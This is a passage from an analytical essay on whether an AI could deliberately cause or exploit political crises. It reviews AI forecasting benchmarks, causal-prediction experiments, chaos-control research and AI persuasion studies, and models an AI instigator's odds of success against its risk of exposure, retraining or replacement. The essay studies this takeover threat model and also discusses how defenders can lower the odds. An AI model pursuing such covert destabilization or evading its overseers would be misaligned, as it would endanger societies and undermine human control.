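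The most direct evidence of what limits forecasting would come from forecasters whose strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. According to the Hindustan Times, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on one changing set of questions. If such systems come to read far more than any person could but stop improving at about the same score, public information probably can't support much better forecasts. If they keep improving, at least part of the apparent limit on prediction was due to human limitations.

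## Whether AI forecasters have passed the human limit

The July result came from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly updates with new questions. Entrants give probabilities for yes-or-no events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have read the answers during training. This and other evidence from 2026 suggests that the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best people at short-range questions about public events, but nobody has shown that they are clearly ahead.

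### Level with the superforecasters

Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed clashes and the like. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often need judgment about one-off events.

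In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models to find evidence and make forecasts, and another to weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. These gaps are too small to show a real difference, but they don't rule one out, especially where the figure is 14%.

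Cassi's system also scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries provisionally ranked above the superforecasters.

### An opponent from 2024

The 39 superforecasters in this comparison made forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had been settled. The overall score gives the two categories equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

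Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. It has a commercial interest in this objection, but several of its points are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better. Some of the market questions also look like dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* reports that the newer AI systems haven't answered any of the questions that the superforecasters did, which the institute confirmed to Good Judgment's Hatch.

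The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each entrant's Brier score with the market's own. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220, but on later questions. The two margins are comparable only if markets were about as hard to beat in both periods.

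Good Judgment's most striking objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Entrants can see the market's price for each market question, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspects that leading systems do something similar.

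Copying the price doesn't explain Cassi's result very well, because a system that only repeated the price would have no lead over it, and Dominus notes that the superforecasters saw the prices too. He puts the probability of a lead like Cassi's arising by chance at 0.4%, but he tested 527 entries, and with that many, a few will look good by luck. After he corrected for this, no entry had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown, and 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it.

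The market prices matter more for a would-be instigator than for the leaderboard, because there is no public market on whether a secret plan will work. The institute runs its own basic language models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. These models lack the leading systems' tools, so the drop for Cassi's system might be much smaller. Still, much of an AI's apparent judgment on market questions may come from the people who set the price.

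The institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than with AI outperforming them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

### Contests on the same questions

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AIs answer the same fifty or so questions, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different ones. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

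Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI alone, and told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win may mean that a good forecaster is easy to build, but it also suggests that luck plays a large part. The AI that came third in the spring was about 40th midway through the summer. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and no question ran for longer than about four months.

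Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where 0 means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
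| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Hatch says that Metaculus's professionals are not the same as Good Judgment's superforecasters, so this result doesn't settle his challenge. But it is better evidence than ForecastBench that the gap has almost closed, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time.

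### How much room is left above the best people

AI forecasters would match people if people were already close to the limit of accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, but AI would also match them briefly on its way to far greater accuracy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives the second possibility about a 70% chance and responds to Daniel Reeves, who argues for the first.

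Reeves relies on a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps most of the remaining error can't be eliminated.

Alexander replies that the percentages make the improvement look smaller than it is. They measure root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. On that measure, a football model based only on which team was playing at home improved by 0.8 percentage points when the researchers added the teams' win-loss records. The market improved on that by another 0.4 points, half the gain that came from knowing how good the teams were. He also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched.

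The 2010 study had already tested that last explanation. In games between a winning team and a losing one, the markets' typical error was about 13 points, against 13.5 for the simple model, still a small advantage. Alexander isn't convinced, because on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the professionals' Brier score is 0.13 better than guessing 50% every time, while the football markets' score was 0.04 better. This shows that football is a poor guide to how predictable politics is, but not that there is room to improve on the professionals, who may already have removed most of the error that anyone could.

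To estimate the room, Alexander uses a rough scale based on Metaculus scores. Guessing 50% every time scores −20, an average person 0, a professional forecaster 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores 40 to 50. He then makes three guesses about how far the best possible AI could exceed the best people, and works out what each would mean for a prediction market that stands at 50% on an event that does happen:

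| Assumed size of the AI's lead over the best people | Highest possible score | AI's average forecast for the event |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| The same as Samotsvety's lead over earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Comparable to a three-pawn advantage in chess | 85 | 62% |

The third anchor comes from the handicap that chess programs can now give top players and still win. That handicap is about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and he assumes a gap of similar proportions in forecasting.

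These estimates are very weak. Alexander says he guessed some of the scores and relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. His second anchor also depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. He gives the team 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adds another 15 to get 65. But he reports that a reviewer thought 40 more realistic for messy real-world conditions, which would reduce the lead to 5 points and the anchor to 45. The chess comparison has a further problem, because chess has no hidden information or randomness, so a good enough player could in principle calculate everything. His anchors are useful mainly for showing what a modest improvement would look like.

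### What a few percentage points would be worth to a plotter

Moving from 50% to 62% doesn't sound like much, but it is worth more than it seems. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and its forecasts on such questions average 50%. Let V be the variance of those forecasts, or how widely they spread around 50%. Then

average forecast for events that happen = 0.5 + 2V

Brier score = 0.25 − V

If the average is 54%, V is 0.02 and the Brier score is 0.23. If it is 62%, V is 0.06 and the score is 0.19. Alexander's anchors therefore imply headroom of 0.02 to 0.06 on these questions.

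Now suppose the AI is equally confident every time. A V of 0.06 means that each forecast is about 24 points away from 50%, so it says either 74% or 26%, and its favoured outcome happens 74% of the time. With a V of 0.02, the figure is 64%. If a plan depends on guessing five such reactions correctly, and the guesses are independent, its chances are:

Guessing at random: 0.5⁵ = 3%

Lowest anchor: 0.64⁵ = 11%

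Highest anchor: 0.74⁵ = 22%

Even on the highest anchor, the plan fails nearly four times in five. This supports the view that nobody could reliably engineer a targeted outcome through a long chain of uncertain steps. But the plan is about seven times as likely to work as one based on random guesses, which would matter to someone who could tolerate failure.

The average also doesn't show how the knowledge is spread across cases. An AI that was certain about 24% of cases and knew nothing about the rest would have the same V of 0.06. A plotter who could pick which opportunities to act on would much prefer this AI, because he could ignore the cases it knew nothing about.

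AI can help with that kind of picking even if it never becomes more accurate than people. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. Someone with a large budget could therefore assess thousands of possible situations as accurately as people now assess a handful.

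### When a trend breaks

Yes-or-no questions may make capable systems look better at forecasting crises than they are. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked language models for a range of possible values, including, for example, one that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. They used data on quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly stop growing.

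In one test, models were given data from the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and had to forecast what came next. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was steady before the same kind of sudden drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The problem arose when accelerating growth ended in a sudden drop, because more capable models were better at detecting the acceleration but too likely to forecast that it would continue.

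The result was similar for real measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no scoring hid the problem. For example, if an outbreak ends with 500 cases, a yes-or-no question about whether there will be more than 100 gives equal credit to two models that both said yes, even if one's high estimate was 2,000 and the other's was two million.

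Knowing the subject helped only sometimes. The more capable models did better again when given the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak, but not when a hyperinflation was identified. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 considered that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

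Most of these tests limited how much the models could reason, and newer systems may do better. But crises often involve this kind of growth. Protests that double every few days can end abruptly when a government makes concessions or sends in troops. A plotter would want to know how large the protests would become, as well as whether they would happen.

### Predicting an event and predicting the effect of causing it

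Matching human forecasters on plain questions doesn't give an AI the ability to steer events, because an instigator needs to know what will happen if he acts. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, makes a similar point in his newsletter Telling the Future. He thinks AI now forecasts nearly as well as skilled humans, but that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know what would make the event more or less likely.

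A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, whatever caused the other. A causal forecast gives the probability if someone deliberately brings the other event about. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 20% of governments are fragile. A fragile government has a 50% chance of its finance minister resigning this year and a 60% chance of falling, and the resignation has no effect on whether it falls. For a solid government, both chances are 5%.

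Chance of falling, given that the minister resigned: (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 44%

Chance of falling, if someone forces a minister out of a government chosen at random: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%

The overall risk is also 16%, so forcing the minister out doesn't change it. Resignations are a good warning sign because they happen more often in fragile governments. The 44% forecast is accurate, but someone who took it as the effect of a resignation would be badly misled.

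AI systems may not be good even at conditional forecasts. In November, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that AIs had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. He gives no figures. The experts he spoke to thought AIs were still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. They hoped to have a better measurement within months.

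They also told him that enough conditional forecasts could be combined into a causal one. In the example, an AI could make separate forecasts for fragile and solid governments, and would find that the resignation made no difference in either group. Ten such background facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a person but possible for an AI with a lot of computation. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The method also needs the right background facts. If Kuran is right, a government's fragility depends largely on what people are hiding, and an AI can't sort governments by something it can't observe.

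### Replaying a game with one change

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. Researchers have avoided this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade, form alliances and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, let the computer play on, and compare the result with the unchanged game.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave language models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. Two small trials altered the game by switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game better when told about the change, but their forecasts could still be far off. In one check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary game and 0.360 when told about the change to a republic,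 which is worse than always answering 50%. Adding a meaningless condition to the questions left its score almost unchanged, at 0.165, so the word "if" didn't cause the worse forecasts.

A larger experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 game worlds and eleven models. The researchers made eleven kinds of change, such as altering a civilization's treasury or its attitude towards a rival. They compared each altered game with an unaltered rerun, and also made placebo changes that should have had little or no effect. They scored the predicted size of each effect roughly as

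1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, the prediction scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

Most models guessed the direction of an effect better than chance. But all eleven scored below 0 on its size in the main test, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 down to −0.65, so they would have done better to predict that the change would have no effect. They overreacted, and shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't always good at predicting the effects of changes. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in the unaltered games but below average at guessing the direction of an effect.

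Some of this weakness can be fixed. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol extra tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds, and its score for effect size rose from −0.60 to +0.13. They estimate that even someone who knew everything about the game except its future random events would score only 0.39. A plotter has no such manual for a real country and can't write one by replaying the country's history hundreds of times.

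A model that is poor at causal forecasts can still give useful advice. Li and colleagues tested an AI player's plans in trial runs of the game, picked the plans that did best, and scored them in further runs. The picked plans scored an average of 2.36 points higher on the game's scoring system when the candidates included plans written with another model's advice than when they included only the player's own plans. In one game, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one, and its advice to spend the remaining gold on a single defender saved two cities.

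It is hard to say how far these results apply to politics. The game is easier in that its computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed rules and don't adapt to being predicted, whereas a government might. But language models have read far more about real governments than about a modified version of Freeciv. The experiments do show that an AI can forecast events fairly well while badly misjudging the effects of its own interference.

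### Underestimating AI

Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress, a subject many of them follow closely. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. The 15% they gave a bot in the Metaculus Cup fits the same pattern. In a survey published in February 2026 and quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030, but AI systems drew level in July 2026.

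Most of these mistakes could come from one wrong assumption about how fast AI would progress, because forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together. That one error could be bad luck, since an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander also considers whether the superforecasters' usual method fails here. They typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case, which works badly when the present is unlike the past.

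If that is the reason, it would also limit an AI that planned to cause a political crisis. No AI has tried to divide a country before, so the AI would have no record of how often such attempts succeed or how people respond once they suspect one. But governments trying to prevent the crisis would have no such record either, and forecasters have so far mostly underestimated AI.

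## Steering by feedback instead of long forecasts

An instigator with no record of earlier attempts could still watch how people respond to his first move and adjust the next one. This is feedback control: observing a system often and correcting it with small pushes instead of planning the whole path in advance. Someone balancing a broom on his palm can keep it upright for minutes even though he can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, because he only has to see which way it is leaning now and move his hand.

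The best answer to the chaos argument is that feedback may let someone steer a system that nobody can predict. Chaos even helps, because a system that magnifies tiny errors also magnifies tiny pushes. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems" for this reason.

### Holding a chaotic system still

In *Controlling chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described how to steer a chaotic system by feedback. Such a system has many states, or repeating cycles of states, that it would stay in forever if nothing disturbed it. They are unstable, so the system soon drifts away. The method is to wait until the system comes close to one, then nudge it back whenever it starts to leave.

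The logistic map, a simple model of an animal population, shows how small the nudges can be:

next year's x = r·x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of the largest possible one, and r is its growth rate. When r is 3.9, the population changes chaotically from year to year. But at one level it would exactly reproduce itself:

x = 3.9·x(1 − x), so x = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.744

Suppose the population is 0.01 above this fixed point. Near the fixed point, the map multiplies any deviation by 2 − r, or −1.9. Next year's population will therefore be about 0.019 too low and the following year's about 0.035 too high, and after five years the population will be 0.27 away. A controller can prevent this by changing r for one year. Each unit of r adds x(1 − x), or about 0.19, to next year's population, so he needs

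0.19 × (change in r) = 0.019, so the change in r ≈ 0.10

Raising r from 3.9 to 4.0 for one year brings the population within 0.001 of the fixed point. A second correction, less than a tenth as large, brings it within 0.00001.

Suppose he can measure the population only to within 0.001. A forecast from that measurement fails after about nine years. If he measures and corrects every year, the error has only one year to grow, and the population stays within about 0.002 of the fixed point for as long as he continues. His forecasts would still fail after about nine years, but each correction requires a forecast only one year ahead.

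A controller who can change r by at most 0.10 can cancel only deviations of up to 0.01, so he has to wait until the population comes that close to the target by itself. If he could change r by only 0.01, he would wait about ten times as long on average. Small pushes also can't hold the population at every level. Keeping it at 0.5 would take a permanent cut in r from 3.9 to 2. Small pushes are therefore enough only for states that the system could already occupy. Similarly, an instigator might find it easier to keep a shaky coalition on the edge of collapse than to start a civil war in a country that was not close to one.

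### Attempts to control the weather

Experimenters have used this method and similar ones to control chaos in chemical reactions, turbulent fluids and heart tissue. The weather has been much harder to control. At the end of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to a meeting in Princeton, where they agreed that deliberately changing the weather might be possible. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, they thought it could matter in the next war, for example if one side caused a drought that ruined the other's harvest. The institute also quotes von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), in which he predicted forms of climatic warfare that nobody had yet imagined.

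American researchers spent the next two decades trying to make rain by seeding clouds with particles on which drops could form. By the early 1970s, the government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification, but its field trials never gave convincing results. The Department of Defense also seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud, but gave up in 1972. The government then cut the budget sharply, and a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques.

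Nobody could tell what the seeding had done, because clouds often produce rain anyway. A participant wrote in 1974 that natural processes could hide the effect of an intervention or work against it. A controller who can't see the effect of one intervention can't use it to correct the next. People also opposed the seeding. When a community tried to make rain, its neighbours downwind hired lawyers to argue that it had stolen theirs. Someone also shot at a cloud-seeding plane.

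AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, even though it is chaotic, if they adjust their inputs daily, and gives cloud seeding as its example. However, Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, say that seeding has had only limited success, mainly because it works only in air that is already supersaturated with moisture.

### Small pushes in a simulated world

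Miyoshi and Sun returned to the problem with a model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables, and its path loops around one of two "wings" and crosses to the other at irregular times. One loop takes about 75 time steps, and the path crosses after a little over two loops on average. They tried to keep the path in one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 loops.

Their controller had no access to the true state of the simulated world. Every eight steps it received measurements with random errors, and used them to run three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose the direction of its pushes. Without control, the system moved by about 1 unit per step, and the typical measurement error was 1.4. With forecasts four loops long, the results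 were:

| Size of each push | Runs that stayed in the chosen wing, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Pushes of 0.05, far smaller than the measurement errors, were nearly always enough. Pushes in random directions didn't work. Large pushes worked less well than small ones, partly because the controller sometimes reacted to false alarms, and an unnecessary push could do harm if it was large but not if it was tiny.

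Control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than about two and a half loops, because a small push takes time to grow and the controller has to predict the crossing early enough for the push to work. Feedback therefore reduces the need for forecasting but doesn't remove it.

Sawada (2024) repeated the experiment in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* and confirmed that Miyoshi and Sun's method sometimes fails even at its best settings. His own method succeeded throughout 16,000 rounds of observation. It also worked with shorter forecasts, but needed larger pushes. This trade-off would matter to anyone trying to steer a society in secret, because people are more likely to notice larger pushes.

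Other experiments relax some of the conditions. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) reports that pushes of up to 0.055 were enough to keep Lorenz's model out of an unwanted state despite random disturbances of up to 0.080. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard prevented extreme events in a larger model that they could observe only partly. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a controller kept an eight-variable model close to its usual behaviour after the force driving it changed.

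These results show that chaos alone doesn't prevent steering. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could steer a real atmosphere, let alone a country. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, the controller made its forecasts with the same equations that governed the simulated world, and every push had exactly the intended size and direction. Sawada notes that models of systems such as the atmosphere can have up to a billion variables, and that his method still needs to be tested on a real case.

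### How much of this a society offers

Control of this kind requires a good local model, frequent observation, an effective way to intervene, and enough time. A local model describes how the system will respond to a small push from its current state. For the logistic map, it consists of two numbers, the −1.9 and the 0.19. AI systems that match good human forecasters on short-range questions may have useful local models of politics, but control also requires knowing the effects of one's own interventions.

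A controller doesn't need to know the strength of his lever very precisely. In the logistic map, he can misjudge it by up to about half and the deviation will still shrink. If he misjudges it by more than its whole strength, his corrections are worse than doing nothing. In the Freeciv experiments, all eleven language models misjudged the effects of changes by more than the average size of those effects. This is only an analogy, because the models made one prediction per change, whereas a controller can learn from each response. But he can learn only if he can separate his own effect from everything else, which the cloud seeders couldn't do.

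Observation looks easier. An AI could read news, prices and public posts all day, while a government might see a new opinion poll once a week. Miyoshi and Sun's controller could work by measuring just one of the three variables, as long as it was the right one, because the equations linked it to the other two. Hidden loyalties are harder to infer, because nobody has an equation for working out an officer's private views from what he says in public.

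Von Neumann observed that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so faster technology had mainly made operations larger instead of shorter. An AI that thinks much faster than people would have plenty of time to study each reaction before its next move, but it couldn't make a party hold its conference sooner. It would also have to keep intervening because, as a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay put it, a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted once you lose contact with it.

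Governments use feedback too. They send more police when a crowd grows and guarantee deposits when a bank is in trouble. Another commenter pointed out that controllers who react faster can counteract someone's push with much less intelligence than was needed to plan it, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without detecting why it cooled. This defence works less well if the AI also reacts faster than the government, or if the government's reaction makes things worse, as when troops fire on a crowd.

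### Persuasion as a lever

The best evidence that an AI could influence people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

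| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

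The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

This is evidence against a low ceiling on persuasion, at least in text. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, because giving a few pence to charity barely tests that.

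The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

To split a faction, an instigator must do more than change its members' opinions. The clerk who would march only in a large crowd might come to despise the government after talking to an AI, but a private conversation wouldn't show her that anyone else was ready to march. Factions also have leaders, funds and rules, and members who have known each other for years. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers warn that AI's advantage may not hold against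 persuaders the audience already trusts. If a chatbot and an old friend disagree, a party member may well believe the friend.

Reaching more people doesn't solve this by itself. Talking to 100,000 people for 14 minutes each takes about 23,000 hours, which is little for an AI that can hold many conversations at once. But 100,000 people would have to want to talk to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay their participants. Since the effects fade, the AI would have to talk to many of them again within months, or reach them all shortly before it needed them to act. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, but nobody has tested that. If a rival faction used a similar AI, their effects might largely cancel out.

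Some individuals matter far more than others, and persuading one general might be worth more than persuading 100,000 voters. But the experiments measured average effects on ordinary people with little at stake, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular general is to change sides.

### Trying again after failure

An unreliable method may be good enough if the instigator can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 45 attempts all fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%.

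This assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failure carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure ends the effort. Then each attempt has three possible results:

Success: 5%

Failure with exposure: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%

Failure without exposure, so he can try again: 85.5%

Since only success or exposure ends the effort, the total chance of success is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%

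He is nearly twice as likely to end up exposed as to succeed, however many attempts he is willing to make. The result depends heavily on the risk of exposure:

| Chance that a failure exposes him | Chance of success within 45 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 15% |

Defenders therefore don't have to make success impossible. If they raise the risk of exposure from 1% to 10%, they more than halve the instigator's chances without making any single attempt less likely to work.

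Assuming that the attempts are independent also favors the instigator, who may not know whether his approach can work at all. Suppose it is equally likely that the approach succeeds 10% of the time or that it never succeeds. His first attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but 45 attempts now give him only about a 50% chance, even with no risk of exposure, because there is a 50% chance that the approach can never work. It could never work in Kuran's third society, for example, where no push can start a revolution. Using different approaches in different countries would make the attempts more independent, though exposure in one country could still end them all.

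Nobody has measured the 5% or the 10%, and both would change. The instigator might learn from failures, which would improve his later chances, but failures might also make the government more watchful, which would reduce them.

### Waiting for a crisis

An AI could also wait for a crisis to arise by chance. Pizarro exploited the Inca civil war without causing it or needing to predict it years in advance. He had to recognize his opportunity when he arrived and act before it passed.

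Most of the chaos argument doesn't apply to an AI that waits for an opportunity, because it needs only a short plan instead of a long one. Barak and Edelman expect an AI's advantage to be greatest with short plans. AI Impacts says that an AI could outplay people at pinball only by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. An AI that waits can do both in politics, by letting the unpredictable events happen without it and then acting while governments are still working out what is going on.

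Recognizing a crisis that has begun is easier than predicting one, but most protests end without bringing down a government, and the AI would have to judge early on which ones would succeed. In the experiments with simulated epidemics, more capable models too readily predicted that accelerating growth would continue. An AI that made the same mistake about protests might act just before they collapsed and reveal itself without gaining anything.

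The AI would also have to prepare before the crisis began. Pizarro could exploit the Incas' civil war because he already had ships, soldiers and horses in the region. An AI would need access to money, communications or allies, and acquiring these could expose it even if it never tried to cause unrest.

The biggest drawback of waiting is that the AI can't choose where or when the crisis happens. In Goldstone and colleagues' test, about two countries a year had a new outbreak of instability, so an AI that could use a crisis anywhere might wait only months. But if it needed a crisis in one particular country with the average risk of about 2% a year, it would wait 50 years on average. Even for a country on the high-risk list, where about 7% had an outbreak each year, the average wait would be 14 years.

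It may not have that long. Its developers might retrain or replace it, governments might improve their defences, and a rival AI might act first. Suppose a suitable crisis has a 10% chance of occurring each year and, in any year without one, there is a 20% chance that the AI loses its ability to act. The chance that the crisis comes in time is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36%

An AI willing to act in any country would be more likely to find a crisis, but it might gain little from it. The countries most prone to instability tend to be poor, and controlling one would give the AI little power over the rest of the world.

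## Causing any crisis compared with causing a particular one

An AI that needed a crisis soon might try to cause one of any kind. This coarse destabilization arguably takes much less foresight than producing a targeted outcome, because a society can fall into disorder in many ways, including bank failures, riots, coups and wars. Very few of them would split a named faction in a chosen month to the instigator's benefit.

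*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of this argument about AI attacks on computer networks, public health and physical infrastructure. Defenders have to hold out in every area because the attacker needs to win in only one. However, the post is about victories large enough for a takeover, and most crises are far smaller than that.

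### Five steps in a row or one shock in five

Suppose a targeted plan has five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, and all five must work. A coarse plan has five separate shocks, each with only a 20% chance of causing a crisis, but one crisis is enough. If the steps and shocks are all independent, then

All five steps work: 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

At least one shock causes a crisis: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The coarse plan is four times as likely to achieve its aim, even though each shock is much less reliable than each step.

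The coarse plan is also much less ambitious. If only one crisis in ten would suit the instigator, and he must accept the first one he gets, his chance of a useful crisis is 0.67 × 0.1, or about 7%. (If he could continue with the remaining shocks after an unsuitable crisis, it would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.) Since 17% is a quarter of 67%, the coarse plan is better only if more than one crisis in four would suit him.

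The assumption of independence also favors the coarse plan. Suppose that in 40% of countries each shock has a 50% chance of causing a crisis, and that in the other 60% no shock can cause one. In a country chosen at random, a single shock still has a 20% chance. But if the first four fail, the country is probably one of the solid ones, and the fifth will fail too. The chance that at least one works is

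0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%

The targeted plan benefits when its steps succeed or fail together. Suppose the instigator is equally likely to understand the country well, so that each step has a 90% chance, or badly, so that each has a 50% chance. The average is still 70%, but the chance that all five steps work is

(0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%

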